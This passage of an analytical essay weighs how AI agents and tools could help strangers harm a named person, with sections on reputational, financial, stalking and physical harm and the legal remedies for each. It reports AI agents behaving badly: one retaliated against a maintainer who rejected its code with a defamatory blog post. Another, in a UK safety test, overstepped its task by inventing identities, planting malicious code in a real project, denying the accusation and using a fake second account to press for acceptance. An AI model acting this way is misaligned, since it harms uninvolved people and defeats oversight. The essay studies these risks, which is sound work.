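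JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, argues that an agent could divide the surveillance of a person into small errands for separate workers. Each worker would see nothing wrong and so have no reason to refuse. Only the agent and its operator would know what the combined results showed. The commentary calls this realistic but gives no actual example. Mehta and Deshkumar likewise present such attacks as scenarios built from things they observed separately.

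There is good evidence that people will do part of a crime without realising it, as many money mules do. In the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, even the two women who carried out the attack may not have understood what they were doing. They put a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and both said they thought it was a prank for television. Malaysian prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges against them. But the suspected organisers were North Korean agents who had gone to Malaysia, so the case doesn't show that anyone could arrange such a killing entirely from a distance.

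Some jobs, such as taking a sealed envelope to the teacher's school, don't need to be split among several workers. Splitting matters more for jobs that would look alarming if one person saw the whole, but it also makes the job more likely to fail. If the man needs five workers and each has an 80% chance of doing his part properly, all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Allowing a second attempt at each part would raise that to about 82%, but replacements take time and money, and some errands can't be repeated without the target noticing.

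Splitting a plan among several workers also creates more witnesses. Suppose a single worker who knew the whole plan would have a 50% chance of telling the police. If five workers each know a fragment and each has a 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 23%, which is better for the attacker. But if each has a 13% chance, the chance of at least one report is back to about 50%. These percentages are invented, and no study of agents hiring people has measured the real ones.

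The company that runs the marketplace may be better placed than any of the workers to notice an attack, because it can see all the errands that one account has posted. But in February, Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign that RentAHuman was screening what people posted, although it did apply other rules. When the lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary registered from Iran, RentAHuman told him that paid tasks weren't available in his country. An attacker could spread the errands over several sites or accounts so that no single company saw them all, but would have to pass each one's payment checks.

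If the police investigate, they can ask the marketplace who paid any worker who comes forward. RentAHuman's terms make the client, here the man who wants to ruin the teacher, responsible for the agent's actions, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains*. If he used his own account, there are five records of payments from him, even though splitting the job among five people hid his purpose from them.

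## What agents have done to named people so far

An agent doesn't have to hire anyone to harm a person if a blog post or an email is enough. In two cases from 2026, AI agents used only such means against particular people. One agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its work. During a British government safety test, another spent more than a day trying to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told the agent in the test to go after a person, and the first agent's operator denies telling it to.

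Both targets maintained open-source software, which anyone may read and offer to improve. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, so an agent needs their approval to get its code into a project.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. According to *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), his account on The Shamblog, AI tools had brought the project a surge of poor submissions, so it required a human who understood the code to vouch for each one. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make matplotlib faster. Shambaugh closed the submission, a step he considered routine.

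On 11 February, the agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that had Shambaugh's full name in the headline. It had searched his past contributions for material to argue that he was a hypocrite, and had searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, it claimed that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom", and it presented invented details as fact. In a second post that day, it listed lessons from the dispute, including that a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy. Shambaugh published his account on 12 February. The agent also posted an apology. It made the submission, the attack and the apology within 59 hours of continuous activity.

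The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes a statement in which the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had installed OpenClaw, free software for running agents, on an isolated virtual machine and given the agent its own accounts. They had also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

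The agent's job was to find and fix bugs, check for replies on a schedule and blog often about its work. When it reported that somebody had commented, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and claimed to have responded to the angry reaction only by telling the agent to act more professionally. One line of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines on either side are denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

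The operator also shared the agent's "soul document", a page of plain English that sets its personality. The document described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It also included instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame this was, because getting a model to behave badly usually takes elaborate tricks and he found no sign of any.

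### Whether the agent acted alone

Shambaugh gives 75% odds that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He gives 20% odds that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human pretending to be an AI was responsible. These are the target's own estimates, but he sets out the evidence against his view at some length.

Most of the evidence he lists rules out a human posing as the agent. The posts were long, came out too fast for a person to have researched and written them, had the usual marks of AI prose, and used a different kind of apostrophe from the operator's statement. But they would have looked the same if the operator had typed one line telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. The evidence that nobody typed such a line is weaker. It is mainly the operator's denial, the agent's comments that guidance came only afterwards, and the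 fact that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which is odd for a troll. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was paying attention.

The doubters point out that nobody can check who the operator is and that the only logs available are of the agent's activity on GitHub, so the statement and the soul document could both be inventions. The operator could also have sent the agent a message at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story took off, which would give a motive for a stunt, although Shambaugh suspects outsiders were cashing in. He also cites an early study estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One reader commented that the attack didn't match the tone of the rest of the agent's blog, and she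 suspected that a person role-playing through the agent had taken the rejection personally.

AI Weirdness, a blog about the oddities of AI, suggests the attack may have happened without anyone intending it, because the soul document isn't obviously hostile. Shambaugh's figure of 75% seems defensible on this evidence, but a much higher one would not be.

Even if the agent did act alone, its operator had given it a blog, told it to answer people without asking, and mostly stopped checking what it did. Either the operator wrote the combative lines in the soul document, or the agent added some of them itself, since the document invited it to make changes. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

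The 20% possibility may be the more worrying one for the schoolteacher, because it would mean that somebody with a grudge got a researched, personal attack on a named stranger by typing a sentence or two. Shambaugh thinks the exact degree of autonomy matters little to potential victims, because personalised defamation is now "cheap to produce, hard to trace, and effective" either way.

Shambaugh's own case is weak evidence that such attacks are effective. He writes that he can handle a blog post, and he was well placed to answer this one because the dispute had taken place in public, where readers could look it up. A teacher accused of something that supposedly happened in an empty classroom has no such record to point to. Shambaugh worries more that an AI screening job applications will one day find the post and treat it as true, and he might never find out.

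### The agent in the British test

In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests of how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which lasted 34 hours according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

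That agent had failed to solve the exercise and began searching the internet for anything connected with it. It found an open-source project whose name matched a keyword from the test. A developer's email address also used a domain that the agent had seen inside the simulated network, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent concluded that getting malicious code into the developer's software would give it control of a machine in the simulation. Every step of this reasoning was wrong, and the people it targeted had no connection to AISI.

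The agent looked up the people behind the project, opened accounts under invented names and submitted a working fix with malicious code hidden in it. GitHub's CAPTCHA stopped it at one point, but it still got its accounts. It also sent the maintainers five file transfers under false identities. Two carried harmful files, and it used the other three to try to persuade someone to accept the code.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent publicly denied the accusation. The agent then posed as an engineer in Germany on a second account, agreed that the code was clean and pressed the maintainer to accept it. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He consulted Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, which supported his suspicions, and he stood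 by his warning. The maintainer refused the code "for security reasons".

Other safeguards helped. GitHub holds back automatic checks on code from first-time contributors until someone approves them, and that hold was still in place. AISI's security staff eventually noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on vigilant people rather than a technical barrier. Demir was there partly by luck. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects to improve his CV.

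He and the maintainer could also test the code by running it in an isolated environment and watching what happened, as Demir did. A head teacher has no such test for a claim about what a teacher said to a pupil. Two invented parents who back each other up might therefore get further with a school than two invented engineers got with a programmer, unless the school insists on knowing who they are.

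### How much the test conditions explain

AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to measure the most the models could do. Neither condition matches how the public gets these models. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

AISI had also accidentally given some of the agents the prompt for an easier network, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the limits of the task. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but notes that some agents went beyond the test even with correct instructions. None of the agents was specifically told not to deceive people. According to a reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's blog, the prompt told them not to give up if their first approach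 failed.

Several outsiders think this set-up explains most of what happened. Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in their rules without breaking any. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*.

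This is a good answer to the claim that the agent had developed aims of its own, but it is less reassuring about agents with a legitimate task and a badly worded prompt, which must be common. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that agents from several developers had used methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have billions of dollars' worth of incentive to prevent this. He infers that the problem is hard to fix.

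It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. At one point it rejected a different attack because the attack could cause real harm. Shortly before submitting the malicious code, it judged that GitHub was "genuinely real". But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent seems to have decided the developers were part of the exercise. AISI had only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its choices.

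Later experiments make it harder to attribute the attack to an honest mistake. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes two analyses published on 23 October. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged that it might cause harm and carried on, frequently reasoning that the targets were simulated. Anthropic restarted the original run from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

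Anthropic saw much the same thing when it edited the transcript of one of its own incidents to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model may not have believed what it was told. That would matter to anyone trying to retrain it, but it wouldn't help the maintainer, who had no way to convince the agent that he existed.

AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so neither is a disinterested judge. AISI said in August that it planned to have METR do an independent review, but METR doesn't appear to have published one. METR's separate review of Anthropic's own incidents doesn't cover the British case.

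### What each agent was given

The table sets the two cases against the five requirements. It assumes that Shambaugh is right about the agent having acted alone.

| Requirement | MJ Rathbun | The Mythos 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Its own | Its own, based on a mistake |
| Access | The operator supplied accounts and a blog | AISI supplied internet access, and the agent opened accounts and found the maintainers |
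| Leverage | No secret; it built an accusation from public records | No secret; it invented people to vouch for its code |
| Money | The operator covered the running costs | AISI covered the running costs |
| Execution | It published the attack itself | It needed the maintainer's approval and never got it |
| What stopped it | Nothing stopped publication | Demir's warning, the maintainer's refusal and AISI's shutdown |

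The Mythos 5 agent gained more access than many sceptics would have predicted. It started with an internet connection and ended up arguing with its target under names it had made up. Neither agent had any real leverage, which fits the earlier finding that AI makes secrets easier to recognise but not much easier to obtain. Shambaugh asks what would have happened if there had been something damaging to find, and links his case to the blackmail that models had committed in laboratory tests. The agent in his case did look for personal information, but found only material for an argument about hypocrisy.

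The outcomes differ most in execution. MJ Rathbun needed nobody's consent to publish, so publishing succeeded at once. If it published to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code, as he believes, it also needed him to give in, and he didn't. The Mythos 5 agent likewise failed when it needed a wary person to agree.

The cases offer no evidence about money or hired help, because neither agent needed much of either. They partly make up for each other's weaknesses as evidence. MJ Rathbun had the kind of job people now give to agents every day, but nobody can prove that it acted alone. AISI has transcripts of what its agent did, but that agent was told to hack and had no filters.

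### How often this happens

The British test clearly shows that an agent can act against an uninvolved person without being instructed to, but how often this happens is much harder to judge.

The Hacker News warns that the 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol are "a count, not a rate", but AISI's report gives the number of runs for each model, which allows a rough comparison. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included an action beyond the test, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). However, the runs influenced each other. One Mythos 5 agent left a login credential where anyone could find it, and agents in three other runs used it, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run that went beyond the test. That run might have stayed within bounds if the credential hadn't been there.

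The long campaign against the maintainer happened in one of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 2%. Anthropic's 83% is compatible with this because it comes from replays that began partway through the run that had already gone wrong. An agent may rarely reach such a point but still be very likely to attack once it does.

How often agents go beyond a test depends heavily on the conditions. At AISI, they did so in about one run in 12. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, according to The Hacker News, and found three incidents against real organisations, or about one in 47,000. Many of those runs presumably had no route to the internet. Other incidents that summer, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, also affected organisations, so they add little to what is known about attacks on chosen people.

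Outside tests, nobody knows how often an agent with a blog attacks a named person who refuses it something, because nobody has counted the refusals. Dividing the one publicised attack by the total number of agents would not give a useful rate. Shambaugh wrote in February that software of the kind behind MJ Rathbun was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, but most of those agents had probably never been refused something by a named person while they also had a blog to complain on.

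The two failures are also poor evidence that such attacks usually fail. If the attacks worked half the time, two in a row would still fail one time in four. Failures are also easier to discover than successes, since a maintainer who accepts malicious code from a friendly stranger has nothing to report until somebody notices that the code is malicious. Even a failure may not be recorded as the work of an AI. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an agent, but Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

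## How the obstacles differ for reputational, financial, psychological and physical harm

The obstacles depend on the kind of harm. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh could publish its blog post without anyone's permission, but taking his savings would have required an irreversible payment, and putting him in hospital would have required a person near his home. The table lists what a stranger would need to harm the schoolteacher in each of four ways, apart from a plan, which all four require.

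| Harm | Access | Leverage | Money | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A photograph or other public trace, and an audience that knows her | None | A dollar or less | Publishing, which needs no helper |
| Psychological | A channel to her that stays open | Useful but not essential, and he can fabricate it | Little | Sending messages again and again |
| Financial | Her consent to a payment, or control of her account | Her trust for a scam, a threat for extortion, none for theft | Some, for accounts and for people to move the money | Cash-out before anyone reverses the payment |
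| Physical | Her location at a particular time | None | A fee, unless he goes himself | Somebody at that place who will do it |

The categories overlap, since a false story that costs the teacher her job also costs her a salary.

### A photograph and somewhere to publish it

A false story about the teacher needs something people recognise, and the photograph on her school's website may be enough. In KIOS's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat estimates that turning anyone's online photo into a convincing fake nude costs a dollar or less. Forgers once needed some skill and an expensive program such as Photoshop, and early users of AI had to install it on their own computers. Now users can type a request into a website. The man doesn't need leverage, because he isn't trying to make the teacher do anything.

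An attacker who wants to damage someone's reputation needs an audience. Early in 2026, X's chatbot Grok provided the picture and a place to publish it in one step. A new feature let users alter photos of real people with short text requests, such as one to put a woman in a bikini, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok then posted the result publicly on X.

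The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The nonprofit, which also counted sexualised images of men and children, classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which implies about three million such images in 11 days.

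With a sample of that size, the sampling error on the 65% is less than one percentage point. The definition of "sexualised" or the sorting could cause a larger error. AI did part of the sorting, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample.

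A separate count partly supports the total. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. Of these people, 81% appeared to be women, which amounts to about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

These figures count images, so they don't show how many people were depicted or how many of those people were the target of a grudge. Still, they show that many people will make such pictures when a one-sentence request is enough. The AI's general intelligence mattered less here than a company's decision about which requests to accept.

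That decision was slow to change. X announced on 9 January that it had restricted image editing to paying users, but The Star reported that other users could still undress people in pictures. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* says Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. By October the company behind Grok had blocked British users of its standalone app from making or viewing pornography. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, had spent most of the year investigating X over the images, and said that month that it was still deciding whether X had broken the law.

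### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act removes

American law now applies to both the person who posts such a picture and the platform that carries it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the ban on publishing intimate images without consent took effect on 19 May 2025 and covers "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes. Platforms had another year to set up a way for victims to report images, and they must remove a reported image within 48 hours. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, according to Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes*.

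The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* requires consent to be voluntary and free from fraud or coercion, so an extortionist who frightens a victim into agreeing to publication does not have valid consent.

The Take It Down Act covers only some of the fake images and videos that could ruin a teacher's reputation. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, a guide by C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims, describes the Act's scope as narrow. An image must show something like exposed genitals or a sexual act. A fake picture of the teacher in a bikini would usually fall outside the Act, as would many of the images that Grok made. A fake video of her shouting a racist insult would also fall outside it, though it might get her sacked more readily than a fake nude would.

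The removal duty also applies only to public platforms, so it doesn't cover a video that somebody emails to the head teacher. Even when the Act does cover a picture, the platform has 48 hours after a report to remove it, which is a long time in a school. If a pupil posts the picture on Friday evening and the teacher reports it within the hour, it can legally stay up until Sunday evening. She also has to find out about the picture before she can report it, and people may not tell her.

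Nevertheless, removing images is probably more effective than chasing the tools. Koltai told KIOS that the websites making these images often register several addresses to avoid being taken offline, and that when one closes, others replace it. The man loses nothing by switching to another image generator, but he would struggle to find another group of people who know the teacher. Britain is putting similar pressure on platforms. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

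### What stalkers used AI for

Most people get over a single cruel message from a stranger. Serious psychological harm usually comes from repetition, so the attacker needs a channel that stays open. If the teacher blocks his number, he can buy another for very little. He can also write to her mother or her colleagues, and she can't block him for them.

Sustained harassment takes persistence, which some stalkers already had before AI. Between September 2021 and February 2023, a Maryland man named Joseph Bourabah harassed several people and their relatives, tenants and former employers. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Maryland man sentenced for relentlessly cyberstalking victims* lists hundreds of incidents, including fake advertisements, invented events and unwanted tradespeople he hired. He was sentenced to more than eight years in prison. An AI agent could do most of the work his harassment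 required.

Prosecutors have since brought several cases in which AI played some part.

| Defendant | What the AI contributed | What he already had |
|---|---|---|
| James Strahler, Ohio | Sexual images and videos of the women he harassed | Past relationships with victims, their home addresses, and ways to reach their mothers and colleagues |
| James Florence, Massachusetts | Some of his fake images, and chatbots that told strangers how to find a victim | Personal acquaintance, home addresses and hacked accounts |
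| Brett Dadig, Pennsylvania | Encouragement and advice | The time and means to visit women's homes and workplaces |
| Darren Zhou, Florida | A place to write about killing his former girlfriend | A six-month relationship and, by his own account, guns and knowledge of her timetable |
| Joshua Stilman, Michigan | Sexual images made from public photographs | No reported relationship, but a way to message a woman with a large following |

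Strahler was the first person convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* describes how he put more than 24 AI platforms and 100 AI models on his phone and harassed at least six women over about six months. He made a video that showed one of them in sex acts with her father and sent it to her colleagues. He also demanded nude photos from the women's mothers, threatening to circulate explicit images of their daughters if they refused. AI gave him material he could not have obtained otherwise, but he left the rape threats on voicemail himself, and they were frightening partly because he mentioned where the women lived.

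A court sentenced a man to 15 years in prison in September 2026, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). His crimes included making sexual images of children, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for harassing adults with deepfakes.

Florence's campaign began as early as 2008, long before AI could generate a convincing nude, and by 2024 he had tormented more than a dozen women. One was a professor he had met through a mutual friend and whose parties he had attended, according to the Plymouth Independent's *Plymouth man allegedly cyberstalked professor online for years*. AI can't have given him access to these women, but he used it in an unusual way near the end. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, he programmed at least three chatbots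 with one victim's name and details, and they held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her.

The chatbots drew strangers into the harassment, and Florence didn't have to pay those people or talk to them. Some strangers who saw his posts contacted victims and demanded real sexual images, threatening to send the fake ones to their families. There is no record of whether anyone the chatbots talked to went looking for the woman. Still, this case is the closest of the five to an AI recruiting intermediaries, although Florence had to supply the identity and contact details himself.

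Dadig stalked 11 women in five states, several of whom worked at gyms or similar businesses, and turned up at homes and workplaces, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports that several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him for harassing women in the summer of 2024, about a year before most of the conduct in the federal case. The indictment alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast and told him that he might meet his future wife at a gym. The chatbot gave him no images or addresses, and much of what is known about its advice comes from Dadig's own accounts.

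Dadig's lawyer blamed severe mental illness, and TribLive reported that Dadig had been in hospital three times that autumn with bipolar disorder. The chatbot may have made him worse, but he was already harassing women and had other reasons to continue. A judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer sentenced to nearly 4 years in prison*.

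After his former girlfriend blocked him, Zhou, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, reached her through other numbers and accounts while telling ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans* says that OpenAI reported him to the FBI and that detectives compared his chats with threatening messages she had saved. El Imparcial's *Hombre de Florida usó ChatGPT para describir cómo asesinaría a su exnovia* (2026) reported that he had also claimed to have bought several weapons and to be watching her movements. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The published accounts don't describe ChatGPT giving him anything he needed for an attack.

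Stilman's case is the most useful for judging what a stranger can do. FOX 2 Detroit's *Oakland County man charged after making AI porn of influencer* reports that he was an anonymous follower in Michigan and his victim was a content creator in Oregon. He used AI to make sexual images from her public photos. He then threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers unless she kept replying to him, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography* (2026). The AI-generated images gave him leverage he didn't have before, and he used it to maintain the access to her that he otherwise lacked.

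But he already had the rest of what he needed because of the woman's work. She published photographs of herself, read messages from strangers and had a large audience that he could name in his threat. A teacher with a private account would have been harder to reach, though he might have found a photograph on her school's website and named the school's parents as the audience. In a separate case that is still pending, prosecutors accuse a New York man of harassing a Georgia college student for months. CBS News' *New York man accused of harassing Georgia student with AI-generated nudes* (2026) reports that he also sent racist messages.

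Prosecutions overrepresent attackers who know their victims, because a woman can often guess that her former partner is behind the messages, whereas an anonymous stranger may never face charges. So although Strahler, Florence and Zhou all knew the women, this doesn't show that strangers rarely do the same. Their cases are better evidence of what AI adds when the attacker already has access. It mostly added pictures, which made existing harassment more humiliating and let it spread to people around the victim.

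### Refunds in different countries

To take the teacher's savings, the man must either control her account or get her to send the money. American and British banks must normally refund her if he uses her password without permission, but if he deceives her into sending the money herself, her protection depends on where she lives.

| Country | If she is tricked into authorising a bank transfer |
|---|---|
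| United Kingdom | Payment firms must normally refund up to £85,000 |
| United States | Federal law gives her no general right to a refund |
| Singapore | The 2024 rules on sharing losses exclude payments she authorised |
| Australia | She can seek compensation if a company broke its duties to prevent scams, but there is no automatic refund |

The British rule splits the cost of a refund equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. A firm may deduct up to £100 from the refund, and it can refuse to pay a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. If a caller posing as the teacher's bank gets her to transfer £20,000 to another British account, she should get back at least £19,900. In the United States, she could lose the full amount unless her bank chose to refund her or recovered the money.

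Britain's rule has a large gap, because it covers only domestic payments to an account that somebody else controls. If a fraudster persuades a victim to buy cryptocurrency in her own name and send it to him, the rule covers neither her bank transfer, which went to an account she controlled, nor the irreversible cryptocurrency transfer that followed. American and British victims of this kind of scam are therefore in much the same position.

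When a victim is refunded, the fraudster keeps what he has cashed out and the two firms bear the loss. The rule hinders him only indirectly, by giving both firms a reason to stop payments and close mule accounts. Splitting the loss is important because only the receiving bank can see money arrive from a stranger and leave again within minutes, and it had much less reason to act before the rule.

By contrast, the refund defeats a man who only wants the teacher to be poorer, even if the police never find him or the money. An attacker with a grudge and an attacker who wants to get rich can therefore face different obstacles when committing the same fraud.

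It would be hard to tell from national fraud figures how much refunds reduce crime. Countries differ in their payment systems and in how willing people are to report fraud. Refunds also give victims a reason to report losses they might otherwise have kept quiet about, so recorded fraud could rise even if the rule reduced crime. Some critics fear that customers will be less careful if they expect their money back. That may be true of a £200 purchase, but few people would hand over their savings more readily because they could apply for a refund afterwards.

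AI helps a fraudster most with persuading the victim, and that persuasion also moves the case out of the category that American banks must refund. The fraudster still has to cash out.

### Why physical harm is the sceptics' strongest ground

Software can't hit anyone, so injuring the teacher requires a person who is willing to do it and is in the same place as her at the same time. A better plan or a more convincing message doesn't remove any of these conditions, so Cegłowski's cat is a better comparison for assault than for defamation.

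Finding her is easier than getting someone to attack her, because her workplace is public and she is there at regular hours. Suppose the man has a 90% chance of learning where she will be and, if he does, a 2% chance of getting someone to go there and attack her. His overall chance is 1.8%. A model that always found her would raise it to only 2%. These odds are invented, but they show why better information helps so little when he is unlikely to get anyone to carry out the attack.

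The man can go himself, as Dadig did, but then he hardly needs AI, and she or a neighbour might recognise him. Otherwise he needs a helper. Gangs do recruit teenagers online to commit violence, but a helper who knows what the job is can take the money and disappear, or talk to the police. Drones and robots might eventually weaken the sceptics' argument, but for now somebody still has to buy one and get it to her street.

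An attacker who makes a false emergency call doesn't have to recruit or pay anyone. In swatting, named after American police SWAT teams, a caller reports a shooting or hostage-taking at the target's address, and the police send armed officers who believe they are saving lives. Public services supply the people, transport and weapons because they have a duty to respond quickly to a report that may be true.

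In December 2017, after two players of an online game quarrelled, Tyler Barriss made a hoax emergency call from Los Angeles about a house in Wichita, Kansas. A police officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, aged 28, when Finch came to the door. A court later sentenced Barriss to 20 years in prison. He had met nobody in Wichita, paid nobody and used no AI. The case shows that a person can kill someone from a distance without an accomplice.

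The case also shows how little control the caller had. Barriss phoned in an address where the intended target no longer lived, and the call led to the death of Finch, who had no part in the quarrel and whom neither player knew. Most such calls end with nobody shot, so a person who wanted to kill a particular teacher couldn't rely on one, but it would be a much more dependable way to terrify her.

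Alan Filion, a Californian teenager, turned these calls into a business. Between August 2022 and January 2024 he made more than 375 hoax and threat calls, about five a week, and advertised prices from $40 to $75. In 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison. Recordings of calls linked to his service had a computer-generated voice, which hid his own. The technology helped, but only modestly, since Barriss had managed without it. Labour was not much of a limit either, since one teenager could already make hundreds of calls.

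AI could allow more people to make a convincing call and make them harder to trace. The defences don't depend much on detecting AI. Emergency staff can check whether other callers have reported gunfire, and in Seattle people who fear a hoax can register their address so that officers know about the risk. Officers who learn that a call may be false can still respond, but more cautiously. Waiting for proof before sending anyone would defeat most hoaxes but would also leave people to die in real attacks.

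### How much can be undone

The four harms also differ in what happens after the attack succeeds. Consider two attacks on the teacher that each have a 20% chance of success and would each do her £10,000 worth of damage. One is a fraud, and the bank refunds 90%. The other is a false video, and apologies and corrections repair a quarter of the damage. The expected lasting loss is the chance of success times the damage times the share that remains:

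- for the fraud, 0.2 × £10,000 × 0.1 = £200
- for the video, 0.2 × £10,000 × 0.75 = £1,500

The video is 7.5 times as harmful, although the two attacks were equally easy. The figures are invented, and £10,000 may be far too low a value for a career. The difference in harm would shrink if the fraudster took cryptocurrency and nobody refunded the victim.

Financial loss is the easiest to repair because other money can replace what was stolen. A bank can refund the teacher without finding the thief, but nobody can simply give her back the opinion a few hundred parents had of her last week. A platform that deletes a picture can't remove the copies on people's phones. Even proving an accusation false may not be enough, as Combi's friend found.

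Psychological harm often continues after the messages stop. One woman whom Dadig stalked moved out of her home and worked fewer hours because she was afraid he would appear, according to Court Watch. A prison sentence may end the contact, but it doesn't restore the income or sleep she lost. Florence had published his victims' names and addresses together with the pictures, and this material remained in circulation after his arrest. In July 2025, ten months after the arrest, the U.S. Attorney's Office said many of the victims were still receiving threats from strangers who had found his posts.

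Physical injuries range from a bruise to death, so an average is misleading. The sceptics' good record on physical harm means that the increase due to AI is probably small, at least while people willing to carry out attacks remain hard to find. Physical harm is still not a minor concern, because a small rise in the chance of a killing can matter more than a large rise in the chance of a refundable fraud.

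Reputational attacks face the fewest obstacles, and the damage they do is difficult to repair. Money lost to fraud can be refunded later, but a school that suspends a teacher over a video before investigating it has already helped spread the accusation.

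## Is it motive and fear of being caught that keep such attacks rare?

Most adults could do serious harm to somebody they know. They have heard a colleague's secrets, kept photographs of a former partner or learned where a neighbour hides her spare key, but very few use any of it to do harm. They have access and leverage, so something else must hold them back. They may not want to hurt anyone, or they may expect the police to catch them. If the same reasons explain why strangers seldom attack, the sceptics and their opponents have been arguing about the wrong limit on attacks.

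Florêncio and Herley addressed part of this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). About 20% of users had a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% had their accounts hijacked each year. Their explanation, like Herley's cost model, is that someone who attacks strangers in bulk has to make money on average, even after banks stop some of the fraud.

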